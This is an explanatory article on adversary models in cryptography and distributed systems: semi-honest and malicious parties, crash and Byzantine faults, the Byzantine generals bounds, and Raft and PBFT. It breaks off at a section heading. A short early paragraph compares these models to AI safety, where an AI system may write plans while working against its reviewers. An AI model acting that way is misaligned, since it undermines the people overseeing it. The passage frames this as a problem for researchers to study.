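# Semi-honest and malicious adversaries in cryptography, and crash and Byzantine faults in distributed systems

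## What the adversary models assume

Cryptography and distributed computing both study how groups of computers can produce a result together when some of them may fail or cheat. The computers agree on a procedure, called a protocol, and each field classifies failures and cheating by how far a participant may deviate from it. In cryptography, a semi-honest adversary follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn more than it should from what it sees, while a malicious adversary may do anything. Distributed computing similarly distinguishes crash faults, where a machine stops and does nothing more, from Byzantine faults, where a machine behaves arbitrarily and may send different values to different machines. A protocol that works under the milder assumption often fails under the harsher one. Designers can usually repair it by using more machines, messages or computing time, or by accepting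 a weaker guarantee.

AI safety has a roughly similar problem, in that people may have to judge plans written by an AI system that is working against its reviewers. Nobody has written down what honest planning is. Cryptographers and distributed-systems researchers have an advantage here because a protocol specifies honest behaviour.

The adversary is a single imagined attacker who controls some of the parties (the participants, whether people, companies or machines) and pools everything those parties see. There are n parties, of which the adversary may control t; f replaces t in distributed-systems papers. If the adversary controls fewer than half of the parties, there is an honest majority, and otherwise a dishonest majority. Two parties who distrust each other always face a dishonest majority, since one party is already half of the total.

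### Two companies with secret bids

Suppose two companies have each chosen a bid for the same contract and want to know whose is higher without revealing the amounts to each other. The first has bid 70 and the second 90. In the simplest procedure, the first company sends its bid to the second, which compares the two and replies with the name of the higher bidder.

If the second company snoops, it answers truthfully and on time, so nothing looks wrong, but it learns its rival's figure and can use it at the next tender. If it lies, it can declare itself the winner whatever number arrives, or wait for the 70 and then bid 71. Encrypting the number would not necessarily prevent it from outbidding its rival this way, because some encryption schemes let a stranger turn an encryption of $100 into an encryption of $101 without learning the original amount. If the second company walks away, it reads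 the 70, works out the result and closes the connection before the first company can learn the result.

Danish sugar-beet farmers did not want their bids for production contracts to reveal their costs to Danisco, the only company in the country that processed the crop, but Danisco had to take part in the auction. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) describes the solution, in which Danisco, the farmers' association and a team of researchers ran the auction as a joint computation among three parties. The auction is widely considered the first commercial use of secure multiparty computation, the branch of cryptography that computes on private inputs and reveals only the result.

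### Security by comparison with a trusted party

Cryptographers define security by comparing a real protocol with an imagined run, the ideal model. In the ideal model, each party privately gives its input to a trusted party whom no one can corrupt, and the trusted party computes the agreed function and returns the results. A real protocol, which has no trusted party, is secure if an adversary can achieve nothing in it that an adversary could not also achieve in the ideal model. One could instead define security with a list of requirements, for example that nobody in an auction learns a rival's bid, makes the result come out wrong, or picks a bid after seeing another. Evans and colleagues object that it is never obvious when such a list is complete.

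For semi-honest parties, the comparison concerns only what they learn. A party's view of a run consists of its own input, the random numbers it drew and every message it received. Write x and y for the two inputs and f₂(x, y) for the second party's result. The protocol protects the first party if an efficient program, called the simulator, can take only y and f₂(x, y) and produce a fake view that no efficient test can tell from the real one. The second party could then have produced a convincing view by itself, so it learns nothing more from the real one. "Cannot tell" means that the test's chance of outputting "real" differs between the two cases by an amount that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the keys grow longer. A second simulator must do the same for the first party's view, and the protocol must produce correct results.

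The procedure in which the first company just sends its bid fails this test. The simulator has only the number 90 and the fact that 90 won, which isn't enough to determine whether the fake transcript should contain 70 or 12.

If the two companies instead wanted the total of their bids, they could swap numbers, and by this definition the procedure would be perfectly secure against snooping, because a company that bid 90 and learns that the total is 160 can work out the other bid of 70 anyway. The definition covers only what the computation reveals beyond the result, so whoever chooses the function has to decide whether the result itself reveals too much.

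Because some functions involve chance, the general definition compares views and results jointly. Suppose each party should receive its own private coin toss, but the protocol has the first party toss one coin and send the outcome to the second, and both use it. Each view alone looks like a single random bit and is easy to fake. The flaw shows only when a view is examined together with both parties' results, because the two coins always match.

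Semi-honest security is a modest guarantee. A party that chooses its "random" numbers non-randomly already violates the model's assumptions, and that is enough to completely break some natural protocols. The model suits participants who trust one another to follow the rules but worry that someone may later break into their stored records. It is also the starting point for many stronger protocols.

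Security against malicious parties requires a different definition because their behavior can't be predicted. *Malicious Security* (Heath, 2025) explains that a semi-honest protocol must withstand one known program, the adversary's own part of the protocol, while a malicious-secure protocol must withstand every polynomial-time program. The definition therefore requires that for every adversary in the real protocol there is a corresponding adversary in the ideal model, again called a simulator, such that the attacker's and honest party's outputs, taken together, look the same in both worlds. Including the honest party's output rules out wrong results as well as leaks.

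In this case the simulator must also work out the attacker's input. A cheating program, unlike an honest company, may have no definite bid, but the simulator must still give the trusted party a number in the ideal model. To find one, it runs the attacker's code, feeds it messages that look genuine and works out from its behaviour what input the attack amounts to. Cryptographers call this extraction. It often involves running the attacker several times, which is allowed because the attacker is only a program. No adversary in the ideal model can win by exactly one every time, as in the trick of bidding 71 against 70, because every bid goes in before any result comes out.

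Quitting early is harder to prevent. Messages travel one at a time, so some party gets the result first, and Heath points out that a cheater in that position can switch off its machine. When half or more of the parties may be corrupt, cryptographers usually allow this in the ideal model instead of trying to prevent it. The trusted party first sends the corrupted party its result, then waits for an instruction to continue or abort. If told to continue, it sends the honest party its result; if told to abort, it tells the honest party only that the run failed. This definition, called security with abort, is weaker than guaranteed delivery, but the cheater still cannot make an honest party accept a wrong answer and must still commit to an input before learning anything. The honest party's secret can affect whether the run aborts only through the result that the cheater was entitled to see.

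Even the strictest of these definitions allows a party to lie about its input. In the ideal model, the second company can give the trusted party a bid of a million when its real bid is 90, so a protocol that matches the ideal model allows this too. The company can also use false bids to learn about its rival's bid. By entering 80, it finds out whether the rival bid more than 80, and if the rival keeps entering the same figure, ten such runs are enough to determine any whole number below 1,000. Each of these runs is secure by definition. A designer who needs true inputs has to use outside evidence, for instance by having an auditor sign each figure and checking the signature inside the computation, which can add considerable overhead.

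### Machines that stop, lose messages or misbehave

Distributed computing approached the problem through reliability. If a bank keeps an account balance on only one machine, its service stops when that machine fails. The bank therefore runs several identical copies of the service, called replicas, and must keep them consistent. *Resilient and Efficient Consensus under Unknown Network Conditions* (Blum, 2023) describes the standard tool, a consensus algorithm, which lets the working machines agree on one output even if others behave arbitrarily.

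Decentralized Thoughts' *The power of the adversary* (2019), a blog post on distributed computing, places the two fields' terms on one scale of four classic types of corruption. Passive corruption is what cryptographers call semi-honest. A crashed replica stops permanently. A replica with an omission fault follows the protocol, but some of the messages it sends or should receive are lost, as happens on a bad network connection. A Byzantine replica can do anything, such as report a balance of 100 to one replica and 0 to another. A fault counts as Byzantine if the machine's behaviour is arbitrary, whether the cause is a thief, a software bug or a damaged memory chip.

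| Type of corruption | Sends false messages | Stops or loses messages | Exposes its secrets to the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest (passive) | No | No | Yes |
| Crash | No | Yes, permanently | No |
| Omission | No | Yes, any of them | No |
| Malicious (Byzantine) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table follows the cryptographers' convention that the adversary cannot read the data of machines that crash or omit messages. Writers on distributed systems often let the adversary read these machines too, since it makes little difference to their results. Under the cryptographers' convention, neither a semi-honest party nor a crashed machine is strictly the weaker opponent, because the semi-honest party only leaks information and the crashed machine only disrupts the protocol.

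"Malicious" and "Byzantine" describe the same behaviour, but the two fields try to protect different things from it. Cryptographers mostly protect secrets and the correctness of results, while distributed-systems engineers protect agreement among the replicas and continued service. In the bank's case every replica holds the balance anyway, so reading everything it receives is part of its normal operation. The basic problem in distributed systems is a replica that goes silent. A secret auction that ends in an abort still meets a respectable definition of security, but the bank's engineers would have failed if their service had stopped in the same way.

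An adversary model must specify how corrupted parties misbehave, how much computing power the adversary has, whether it chooses which parties to corrupt in advance or during the run, and whether it can move from one party to another. Some models also include a motive. For example, a covert adversary may cheat in any way but prefers not to be caught.

### A stronger adversary, but not a stronger definition

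Under the standard definitions, a protocol that is secure against malicious adversaries is not always secure against semi-honest ones, even though a malicious adversary can do everything a semi-honest one can. Hazay and Lindell (2010) explain this in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security*.

For example, suppose two directors of a company can each veto a deal. The first has a bit x and the second a bit y, with 1 meaning a veto. The second director should receive x OR y, which is 1 if at least one of them vetoed, and the first should receive nothing. In the simplest protocol, the first director sends x and the second computes x OR y.

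The protocol is not secure against a semi-honest second director. If the second director has vetoed, then y = 1 and the result is 1 whatever the first director did, so the result carries no information about x. But the second director also sees x in a message. For the protocol to be secure, a simulator would have to fake that message from only y = 1 and the result 1. These inputs are the same whether x is 0 or 1, so the simulator produces each possible fake with the same probability in both cases, and for at least one value of x its fake is wrong at least half the time.

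Against a malicious second director, the simulator may send the trusted party any input it likes, which it could not do in the semi-honest case. It sends 0, receives x OR 0, which is x, and passes that to the attacker as the first director's message, exactly matching the real protocol. If the first director is the cheater, the simulator forwards whatever bit the cheater sends, treating a missing or garbled message as an abort, and the second director gets the same result in the real and ideal worlds. The protocol is therefore secure against malicious parties even though it leaks information to semi-honest ones.

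The malicious definition gives the adversary more power in the real protocol, but it also lets the adversary's counterpart in the ideal model lie about its input, so more behaviour counts as harmless. The University of Illinois' *Homework 2* (2025) uses the same example with AND in place of OR, so the simulator enters 1 instead of 0. The trick works only if just one party receives a result. If the first director also learned the outcome, a simulator that entered 0 to discover x would change what the first director is told, and the test would detect the difference.

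Hazay and Lindell repair the anomaly by letting the semi-honest adversary change its input before the run begins, after which it follows the protocol exactly. Its simulator may then change the input too, and malicious security does imply semi-honest security in this amended sense. The amendment is easy to defend, since nobody can stop a party from choosing its own input, but it means that the crude veto protocol counts as secure. Someone who expects the second director to vote sincerely, and still wants the first director's vote hidden in that case, needs a protocol that meets the original semi-honest definition as well as the malicious one.

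Even with the amendment, the malicious definition also places no limit on what honest parties learn about each other. *MPC with Friends and Foes* (Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky, 2020) gives the example of protocols that split each secret into pieces so that t pieces reveal nothing and t + 1 reveal everything. An attacker who controls t parties can send all its pieces to one honest party, which can then add its own piece and read everybody's inputs. This does not violate the standard definition. Assuming more cheaters does not always help, because some protocols that withstand t + 1 malicious parties still let t malicious parties leak secrets to an honest one. The paper proposes a stricter definition, which also requires that what any group of up to h honest but curious parties sees can be simulated. With guaranteed delivery of results and an adversary of limited computing power, every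 function has a protocol that meets this definition exactly when 2t + h is smaller than n, the total number of parties. Three parties are ordinarily enough to tolerate one cheater, but four are needed to protect against one curious honest party as well.

### Building blocks and costs

Secret sharing, one of a few tools that recur in nearly all protocols of this kind, splits a value into shares that reveal nothing about it until enough of them are combined. The simplest versions need all of the shares. To share the bit string 1011 by XOR (which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree), one can draw a random string such as 0110 as the first share and compute the second, 1101. Either share alone is random, but the XOR of the two is the secret. To share the number 42 by sum, using remainders after division by 100, one can draw 17 and 88 at random and let the third share be 37, since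 the three add up to 142. Sharing by sum is especially useful because people who hold shares of two secrets can each add their own shares, without communicating, to get shares of the total.

A commitment prevents a company from changing its bid and prevents its rival from reading the bid until the company reveals it. To make one, the company can publish a hash (a short fingerprint that is infeasible to reverse) of the bid joined to a long random number, then reveal the bid and the number later. Without the random number, the rival could hash every plausible bid and look for a match. Whether commitment needs cryptography depends on the adversary model. If the parties are semi-honest, the company can keep its bid private and send it when the time comes, because by assumption it sends the true one.

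Oblivious transfer lets a receiver obtain one of a sender's two messages without the sender learning which. For example, a seller of two market reports could deliver the one a customer has paid for without learning which one it was. The University of Toronto's *Lecture 10* describes why the two obvious attempts fail. If the sender sends both messages, the receiver learns too much, and if the receiver names its choice, the sender does. Oblivious transfer is enough to build a secure computation of any function, without further assumptions.

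A digital signature is a tag that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If a replica signs "balance 100" for one machine and "balance 0" for another, those two machines can compare the messages and prove to a third that the replica signed both.

Protecting against a stronger adversary can require more parties, since some guarantees need more honest participants than others. It can also require the parties to send more data, spend more computing time and go through more rounds, in which they must wait for each other's messages before going on. These requirements do not rise and fall together. In *SoK*, De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) ran many protocols on the same set of tasks and found that none was best in every case. Limiting the network's capacity could change which protocol finished first. They advise using the smallest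 group of parties that meets the threat, because time and traffic often grow faster than the number of participants.

The last drawback is a weaker guarantee. A designer may settle for security with abort where guaranteed delivery would be impractical or impossible, or accept a small probability that cheating goes undetected, which the cheater cannot raise by computing more. This probability is called the statistical error, and Evans and colleagues give 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion) and 2⁻⁸⁰ as typical choices.

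## The Byzantine generals: how many parties one liar requires

In the 1970s NASA was studying airliners that would burn less fuel because they had smaller stability margins. A computer would have to keep such an aircraft under control for the whole flight. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes the machine that SRI International, a research institute in California, was designing for the job. Several processors would run each calculation, and any processor that needed the result would usually take a two-out-of-three vote. The failure rate had to be too low to measure by testing, so the designers had to prove that the system was reliable enough. They could not ignore a failure just because it looked "unrealistically malicious"; they had to show that it was sufficiently improbable.

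Clocks gave them the most trouble. The processors' clocks drift, so they have to resynchronise from time to time. In the traditional method, each of three clocks reads the other two and resets itself to the middle value. Suppose clock A shows 2 milliseconds past the hour and clock B shows 1. Clock C is faulty, and its output pulse is so degraded that A reads it as 3 while B reads it as 0. A has the values 1, 2 and 3, and B has 0, 1 and 2. Each clock's own value is the middle one, so neither clock changes. If this keeps happening, the two good clocks drift apart until the system fails. Wensley and colleagues reported that no method can work with three clocks if the faulty one may behave arbitrarily, and they gave a method for four.

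Pease, Shostak and Lamport published the general result in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). Lamport wrote in a later note on the paper that people had generally assumed until then that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them. The three researchers retold the problem as a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) because Lamport had noticed that a story about dining philosophers had drawn a lot of attention to a less important problem. The generals were originally Albanian, but became Byzantine after a colleague pointed out that Albanians living outside Albania might object.

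In the story, several generals surround an enemy city and communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, sends the others, the lieutenants, an order to attack or retreat. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, may be traitors. The generals need a procedure that meets two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

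The commander stands for any component that supplies a value, such as a clock or a sensor, and the lieutenants stand for the processors that use it. If the commander is a traitor, the loyal lieutenants can follow any order as long as they all follow the same one. Connecting every processor to the same wire doesn't guarantee agreement, because a faulty sensor can send a marginal signal that some processors read as 0 and others as 1.

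The basic version uses what Lamport and colleagues call oral messages. Every message arrives intact, the recipient knows who sent it, and the recipient notices if an expected message doesn't arrive. But the sender controls the contents, so a traitor can misreport what somebody else said.

### Why three generals cannot cope with one traitor

Suppose there are two lieutenants, who tell each other what the commander ordered. The first has received "attack", and the second reports having received "retreat". The commander may be loyal and the second lieutenant lying, or the second lieutenant may be honest and the commander may have sent two different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same messages either way. The second condition requires an attack if the commander is loyal, so the first lieutenant has to attack in both cases.

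By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who receives "retreat" from the commander must retreat, whatever the other lieutenant reports. A traitorous commander can therefore send "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to the other. Even though both relay their orders truthfully, one attacks and the other retreats, which violates the first condition.

This argument covers only one exchange of reports, and further exchanges might conceivably help. Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of such informal reasoning, since they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The 1980 paper has a rigorous proof for any number of rounds. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) gives a shorter one, which *Foundations of Blockchains* (Roughgarden, 2021) explains with a thought experiment.

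Assume that some procedure does work for three generals. Install it on six machines and connect them in a ring, in this order:

- a commander with the order "attack"
- a first lieutenant
- a second lieutenant
- a commander with the order "retreat"
- another first lieutenant
- another second lieutenant, connected back to the "attack" commander

Each machine has two neighbours in the roles the procedure requires, so it can run its part normally. Any two neighbours receive exactly the messages they would receive in a real three-general run where the third general is a traitor simulating the other four machines. The procedure must therefore give the right result for every neighbouring pair. The first lieutenant beside the "attack" commander must attack, and the second lieutenant beside the "retreat" commander must retreat. But these two lieutenants are also neighbours, and the messages they receive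 match a run with a traitorous commander, so they must both do the same thing. These requirements contradict each other, so the assumed procedure does not exist.

The result extends to larger armies. If six generals could cope with two traitors, three generals could cope with one by each playing two of the six parts. A single traitor among the three would corrupt only two parts, which the six-general procedure tolerates. But three generals cannot cope with a traitor, so six cannot cope with two. In general, if n is at most 3f, three generals can divide the n parts so that nobody plays more than f of them. Coping with f traitors therefore takes at least 3f + 1 generals. The same one-third limit also appears when parties compute on secret shares.

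Three generals cannot agree on an approximate time either. Suppose they could agree to attack within ten minutes of one another, and within ten minutes of the time in a loyal commander's order. The commander could then send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant whose time is 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one whose time is 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would copy the other's decision, or retreat if the other was also undecided. This would solve the original problem, which is impossible.

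### Four generals with oral messages

With four generals and at most one traitor, two rounds of messages are enough. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants, and each lieutenant then tells the other two what the order was. Every lieutenant has three reports, one from the commander and two from colleagues, and follows the majority. A missing message counts as "retreat", and a lieutenant who finds no majority also retreats.

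The table lists all nine messages in each of two runs. In the first, the commander is loyal and orders an attack, and Lieutenant 3 lies about the order. In the second, the commander is the traitor and sends Lieutenant 3 a different order than the other lieutenants receive.

| Message | Lieutenant 3 is the traitor | The commander is the traitor |
|---|---|---|
| Commander to Lieutenant 1 | attack | attack |
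| Commander to Lieutenant 2 | attack | attack |
| Commander to Lieutenant 3 | attack | retreat |
| Lieutenant 1 to Lieutenant 2 | attack | attack |
| Lieutenant 1 to Lieutenant 3 | attack | attack |
| Lieutenant 2 to Lieutenant 1 | attack | attack |
| Lieutenant 2 to Lieutenant 3 | attack | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 to Lieutenant 1 | retreat (a lie) | retreat (true) |
| Lieutenant 3 to Lieutenant 2 | retreat (a lie) | retreat (true) |

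In the first run, Lieutenants 1 and 2 each have two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", so they attack, as the loyal commander ordered. In the second, all three lieutenants have the same count, so they all attack.

Lieutenants 1 and 2 receive the same messages in both runs, so they still can't tell who the traitor is. With four generals they don't need to know, because attacking is right in either case. The method works for any orders the commander sends. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one, so the majority is correct. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they make the same decision.

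Tolerating two traitors requires seven generals and a third round of messages. The commander and one lieutenant might both be traitors, and that lieutenant could tell different colleagues different things. Each lieutenant therefore relays the order by acting as commander in a separate run of the one-traitor algorithm with the other five lieutenants. Each additional traitor adds another layer of these runs. With n generals and f traitors, the first round takes n − 1 messages, the second (n − 1)(n − 2), and the last (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1). With the fewest generals possible, the total is 9 messages for one traitor, 156 for two, 3,609 for three and 108,384 for four.

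Other algorithms avoid this growth. *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1982) gives one for oral messages whose message count grows no faster than n⁵. It still needs more than 3f parties, and it takes 4f + 4 rounds instead of the original's f + 1.

### Signed orders

Three generals cannot guarantee agreement if one is a traitor, because a lieutenant can lie about what the commander said. Digital signatures prevent this. If a loyal commander signs "attack", a traitorous lieutenant can pass the order on or keep quiet, but cannot forge the commander's signature on "retreat". The other lieutenant has only one signed order and obeys it.

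With signed messages, three generals can cope with one traitor. If the commander is the traitor and signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants exchange what they received. Both then have the same two orders, and his signatures prove that the commander is a traitor. They follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating whenever they hold conflicting signed orders.

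With more traitors, the lieutenants also have to guard against late messages. A traitorous commander might sign a second order and give it to an accomplice, who shows it to one loyal lieutenant too late for that lieutenant to warn anybody. Lamport and colleagues therefore have each lieutenant sign a new order before passing it on, and the exchange lasts f + 1 rounds. An order that first reaches a lieutenant in the last round must carry f + 1 different signatures, at least one of them from a loyal general who has already sent the order to everyone else. The loyal lieutenants finish with the same set of orders, however many traitors there are.

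Dolev and Strong reduced the traffic by having each general relay only the first two different orders, since two are enough to expose the commander. The number of messages then grows no faster than n².

The proof with six machines no longer applies, because a traitor who simulated the other four would have to forge loyal generals' signatures. Roughgarden points out that this requires the generals to know one another's public keys before they start.

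If the faults are accidental, the signatures can be very simple. Lamport and colleagues suggest multiplying each message by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by a large power of two. A malfunctioning processor is very unlikely to produce the right signature by chance, though a human attacker might work out the secret. Lamport later complained that most people had missed this. They rejected the signed algorithms because real digital signatures took too much computation, and built systems with 3f + 1 processors where 2f + 1 would have been enough.

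### How many parties f faults require

A signed algorithm can tolerate any number of traitors when there is a single commander, but Lamport's figure of 2f + 1 is for a slightly different problem. In many systems there is no commander, and each party has its own input, such as a sensor reading. If all the loyal parties have the same input, they must settle on that value. Signatures show who reported a reading, but not whether it is true. Suppose half the parties have the input 0, the other half have 1, and all of them follow the protocol. If half the parties may be traitors, the first half must allow for the possibility that the second half are traitors pretending to have 1, so it must settle on 0. The second half must settle on 1 for the same reason, and the loyal parties disagree. With 2f + 1 parties, each can broadcast its signed input and then take the majority.

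The number of parties needed also depends on whether they know how long messages can take. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), studied networks where the delay has an unknown limit, or where a known limit holds only after some unknown time. The table gives the smallest number of parties that can tolerate f faults with a deterministic protocol, one that makes no random choices.

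| Type of fault | One commander's broadcast, known delays | Agreement on separate inputs, known delays | Agreement on separate inputs, uncertain delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | f + 1 | f + 1 | 2f + 1 |
| Byzantine, with signatures | f + 1 | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

An entry of f + 1 means the protocol tolerates any number of faults as long as one party still works. Signatures make no difference for crash faults, because crashed machines never lie. The last column comes from Dwork and colleagues, and the 3f + 1 entries for known delays come from Pease and colleagues. For signed messages with known delays, Dwork and colleagues' own table allows any number of faults instead of listing 2f + 1, but the algorithm behind that entry assumes that a single sender has signed the starting values, which makes the problem a broadcast.

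Uncertain delays make crashes harder to handle because a silent machine may only be slow. If 2f machines split into two halves and the messages between them are late, each half must eventually decide without the other, since the other may have crashed, and the two can decide differently. With Byzantine faults, signatures don't prevent such a split among 3f parties. The f liars can sign one set of messages for one group of f loyal parties and a contradictory set for the other. If the two groups' messages to each other are late, both groups decide before they can compare signatures and discover the fraud. PBFT, a protocol for replicated services, therefore uses 3f + 1 replicas.

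The table has no column for a commander's broadcast with uncertain delays because such a broadcast is impossible even if the only possible fault is a crash. If the commander has crashed, the lieutenants must eventually act without an order, but a loyal commander's order might arrive just after they do. Dwork and colleagues note that if no limit on delays ever holds, even agreement on separate inputs is impossible if one party might crash.

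The f + 1 entry for signed broadcasts also assumes that only the participants need to know the outcome. Decentralized Thoughts (2021) points out that a replicated service has to prove its decisions to others as well, and so cannot tolerate as many faults. If half the replicas lie, a client that gets one answer from each half cannot tell which is correct.

### Rounds of messages

Byzantine faults can require more machines than crashes, but they don't raise the minimum number of rounds. The 1982 algorithms for oral and signed messages both take f + 1 rounds, and so does a simple protocol for crashes. In each round of that protocol, every machine sends all the values it knows to every other machine, and after the last round it picks the smallest. With at most f crashes, at least one of the f + 1 rounds has no crash, and after that round all the working machines know the same values.

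With at least f + 2 machines, no deterministic protocol can always finish in fewer than f + 1 rounds, even if machines only crash. Decentralized Thoughts gives a proof based on one by Aguilera and Toueg (1999), in which an adversary crashes one machine per round and keeps both 0 and 1 possible as results for as long as it can. For some starting inputs, both are possible at the outset. Suppose that the next round always settled the result, however it went. Then two runs would lead to different results despite differing only slightly, for example in whether a crashing machine's last message reached one particular recipient. The adversary can crash that recipient at the start of the following round, before it passes anything on. The remaining machines can't tell the two runs apart, so they must reach the same result in both, which is a contradiction. The adversary can therefore keep both results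 possible through round f − 1. In round f, one last crash can leave one machine with a message that another lacks, so the machines cannot always decide by the end of that round.

Dolev and Strong proved the same limit for protocols with signatures, even if the faulty machines do nothing worse than fail to relay messages. This limit is for the worst case. Protocols that make random choices can finish in a constant number of rounds on average, however many faults they tolerate, although some runs still last f + 1 rounds.

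## Running one service on many machines: Raft and PBFT

A bank's replicas have to agree on every request that customers send and on the order of those requests, whereas the Byzantine generals have to agree only once. Suppose an account holds 50, and a withdrawal of 80 and a deposit of 40 arrive at about the same time. A replica that handles the deposit first pays out the 80 and ends with a balance of 10, while one that handles the withdrawal first refuses it and ends with 90. The replicas stay identical if they start in the same state, run the same deterministic program and execute the same requests in the same order. Engineers call this state machine replication, and the hard part is agreeing on the order.

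Raft and PBFT (Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance) are both protocols for running one service on many machines. Raft tolerates only crashes. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents it as equivalent to Paxos, an older protocol by Lamport, and just as efficient, but easier to understand. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) introduced PBFT for machines that may also send false messages.

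### What one possible crash rules out

Both protocols have to work on networks where a message can take arbitrarily long to arrive. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1982) that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision on such a network if even one machine might crash. Most writers date the result to 1985, when a journal published it.

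The proof resembles the one for f + 1 rounds, except that the adversary delays messages instead of crashing machines. It starts from inputs that leave both 0 and 1 possible as results. If delivering some message now would settle the result, the adversary first delivers other messages, chosen so that both results are still possible after that message arrives. Such a choice always exists, because otherwise the result would at some point depend on the order in which a single machine received two messages. The other machines must be able to decide without that machine, since it may have crashed, and their decision can't depend on an order they have no information about. The adversary can therefore prevent a decision forever, even while eventually delivering every message and crashing no machines.

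Designers can get around this by assuming partial synchrony, the model in which some limit on delays eventually holds. The replicas must never contradict each other, however slow the network is (safety), but they need not make progress unless messages arrive reasonably promptly (liveness). The citation in *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007), an award from DISC, a conference in the field, credits the 1988 paper by Dwork and colleagues with contributing to this understanding.

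Keeping safety independent of timing is especially important if someone is attacking the network. Two systems that preceded PBFT, Rampart and SecureRing, used timing to identify replicas that seemed faulty, and expelled them. Castro and Liskov point out that an attacker could take over one replica, have it follow the protocol, and slow down the honest replicas until the group had expelled enough of them to break safety. PBFT avoids this attack by never expelling replicas.

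### How many replicas have to answer

In Raft, one replica is the leader for a numbered term. The leader gives each request the next position in its log and sends the request to the other replicas, the followers. Once a majority of replicas, including the leader, has stored the request, it is committed, and the leader executes it and answers the client. If a follower stops receiving messages from the leader, it becomes a candidate in a new term and needs votes from a majority to become leader. A replica does not vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own.

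With 2f + 1 replicas, f may have crashed, so the leader can't wait for more than f + 1 to store a request. Any two groups of f + 1 share at least one replica, because 2(f + 1) − (2f + 1) = 1. Every majority that could elect a new leader therefore includes a replica that has stored the latest committed request, and that replica won't vote for a candidate that lacks it.

A single lying replica can break Raft. Suppose the leader in a group of three replicas tells one follower that the entry at position 5 in the log pays Alice, and tells the other that it pays Bob. Each follower stores what it received and forms a majority with the leader, so both payments are committed. The only replica in both majorities is the lying leader. *T-RBFT* (2026) lists this attack and a simpler one, in which the leader alters a transaction before passing it on.

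In PBFT, any two quorums, the groups of replicas whose answers are collected, must share at least one honest replica. Since f of the n replicas may not answer, a quorum can have only n − f members, and any two quorums share at least n − 2f replicas. The replicas that didn't answer may be honest but slow, so up to f of the shared replicas may be Byzantine, which leaves at least n − 3f honest ones. To guarantee at least one, n must be at least 3f + 1. When n = 3f + 1, each quorum has 2f + 1 members, and any two share at least f + 1.

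| Protocol | Faults tolerated | Replicas | Quorum | Smallest overlap | Honest replicas in that overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raft | 1 crash | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1, since nobody lies |
| PBFT | 1 liar | 4 | 3 | 2 | at least 1 |
| Raft | 3 crashes | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1, since nobody lies |
| PBFT | 3 liars | 10 | 7 | 4 | at least 1 |

### PBFT step by step

PBFT calls its leader the primary, the other replicas backups, and each leader's term a view. The role of primary passes from replica to replica in a fixed order. A client sends the primary a signed, timestamped request, which then goes through three phases.

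1. Pre-prepare: the primary gives the request a sequence number and sends the number, with a hash of the request, to the backups. A backup accepts this only if it has not already accepted a different request with the same number in the same view.
2. Prepare: each backup tells all the other replicas which request it accepted. A replica has "prepared" the request once it holds the primary's message and 2f matching ones from backups. Two different requests cannot both get this far with the same number, because their quorums would share an honest replica that had backed both.
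3. Commit: each replica that has prepared the request tells all the others. A replica that holds 2f + 1 of these messages executes the request, after any with lower numbers, and sends the client the result.

The commit phase ensures that an executed request keeps its number when the primary changes. Suppose there were no commit phase, and one of four replicas executed a request as soon as it had prepared it, then lost its network connection. The other three, one of them faulty, choose a new primary. The two honest ones may not have received enough messages to prepare the request, and the faulty one can deny having received it, so the new primary could assign the same number to a different request. With the commit phase, at least f + 1 honest replicas have prepared a request before any of them executes it, and any 2f + 1 replicas that take part in the change of primary include at least one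 of those f + 1.

Raft doesn't need the extra phase because it assumes that leaders follow the protocol. If a follower receives an entry from the leader, no other follower has received a different one for the same position in that term.

A backup starts a timer when it receives a request. If the timer runs out before the request is executed, the backup asks for a new primary and sends proof of everything it has prepared. The next primary gathers 2f + 1 such messages, including its own, and proposes the prepared requests again under their old numbers. It also forwards the messages so the backups can repeat its calculation and reject a wrong list. The waiting time doubles after each failed attempt, so even a slow network eventually has enough time.

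| Lie or sabotage | What blocks it |
|---|---|
| The primary invents or alters a request | The client's signature |
| Someone replays an old request | The client's timestamp |
| The primary gives two requests the same number | The prepare phase |
| The primary picks a huge number to use up the supply | Backups accept only a limited range of numbers |
| The primary ignores a request | The client sends it to every replica, and their timers run out |
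| A new primary drops a committed request | The commit phase and the forwarded proofs |
| Liars try to force out an honest primary | A change needs requests from at least f + 1 replicas |
| A replica sends the client a false result | The client waits for f + 1 identical results |

Some misbehaviour remains possible. A lying replica can leak all the data it holds, and a dishonest client can write garbage into any file it has permission to change. The primary also chooses values that replicas can't compute independently, such as the time at which a file changed, and it could send everyone the same wrong time. The backups need a rule for checking such values. In Castro and Liskov's file system, the backups use the larger of the proposed time and one tick more than the latest earlier time, so the times at least never run backwards.

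### Counting the messages

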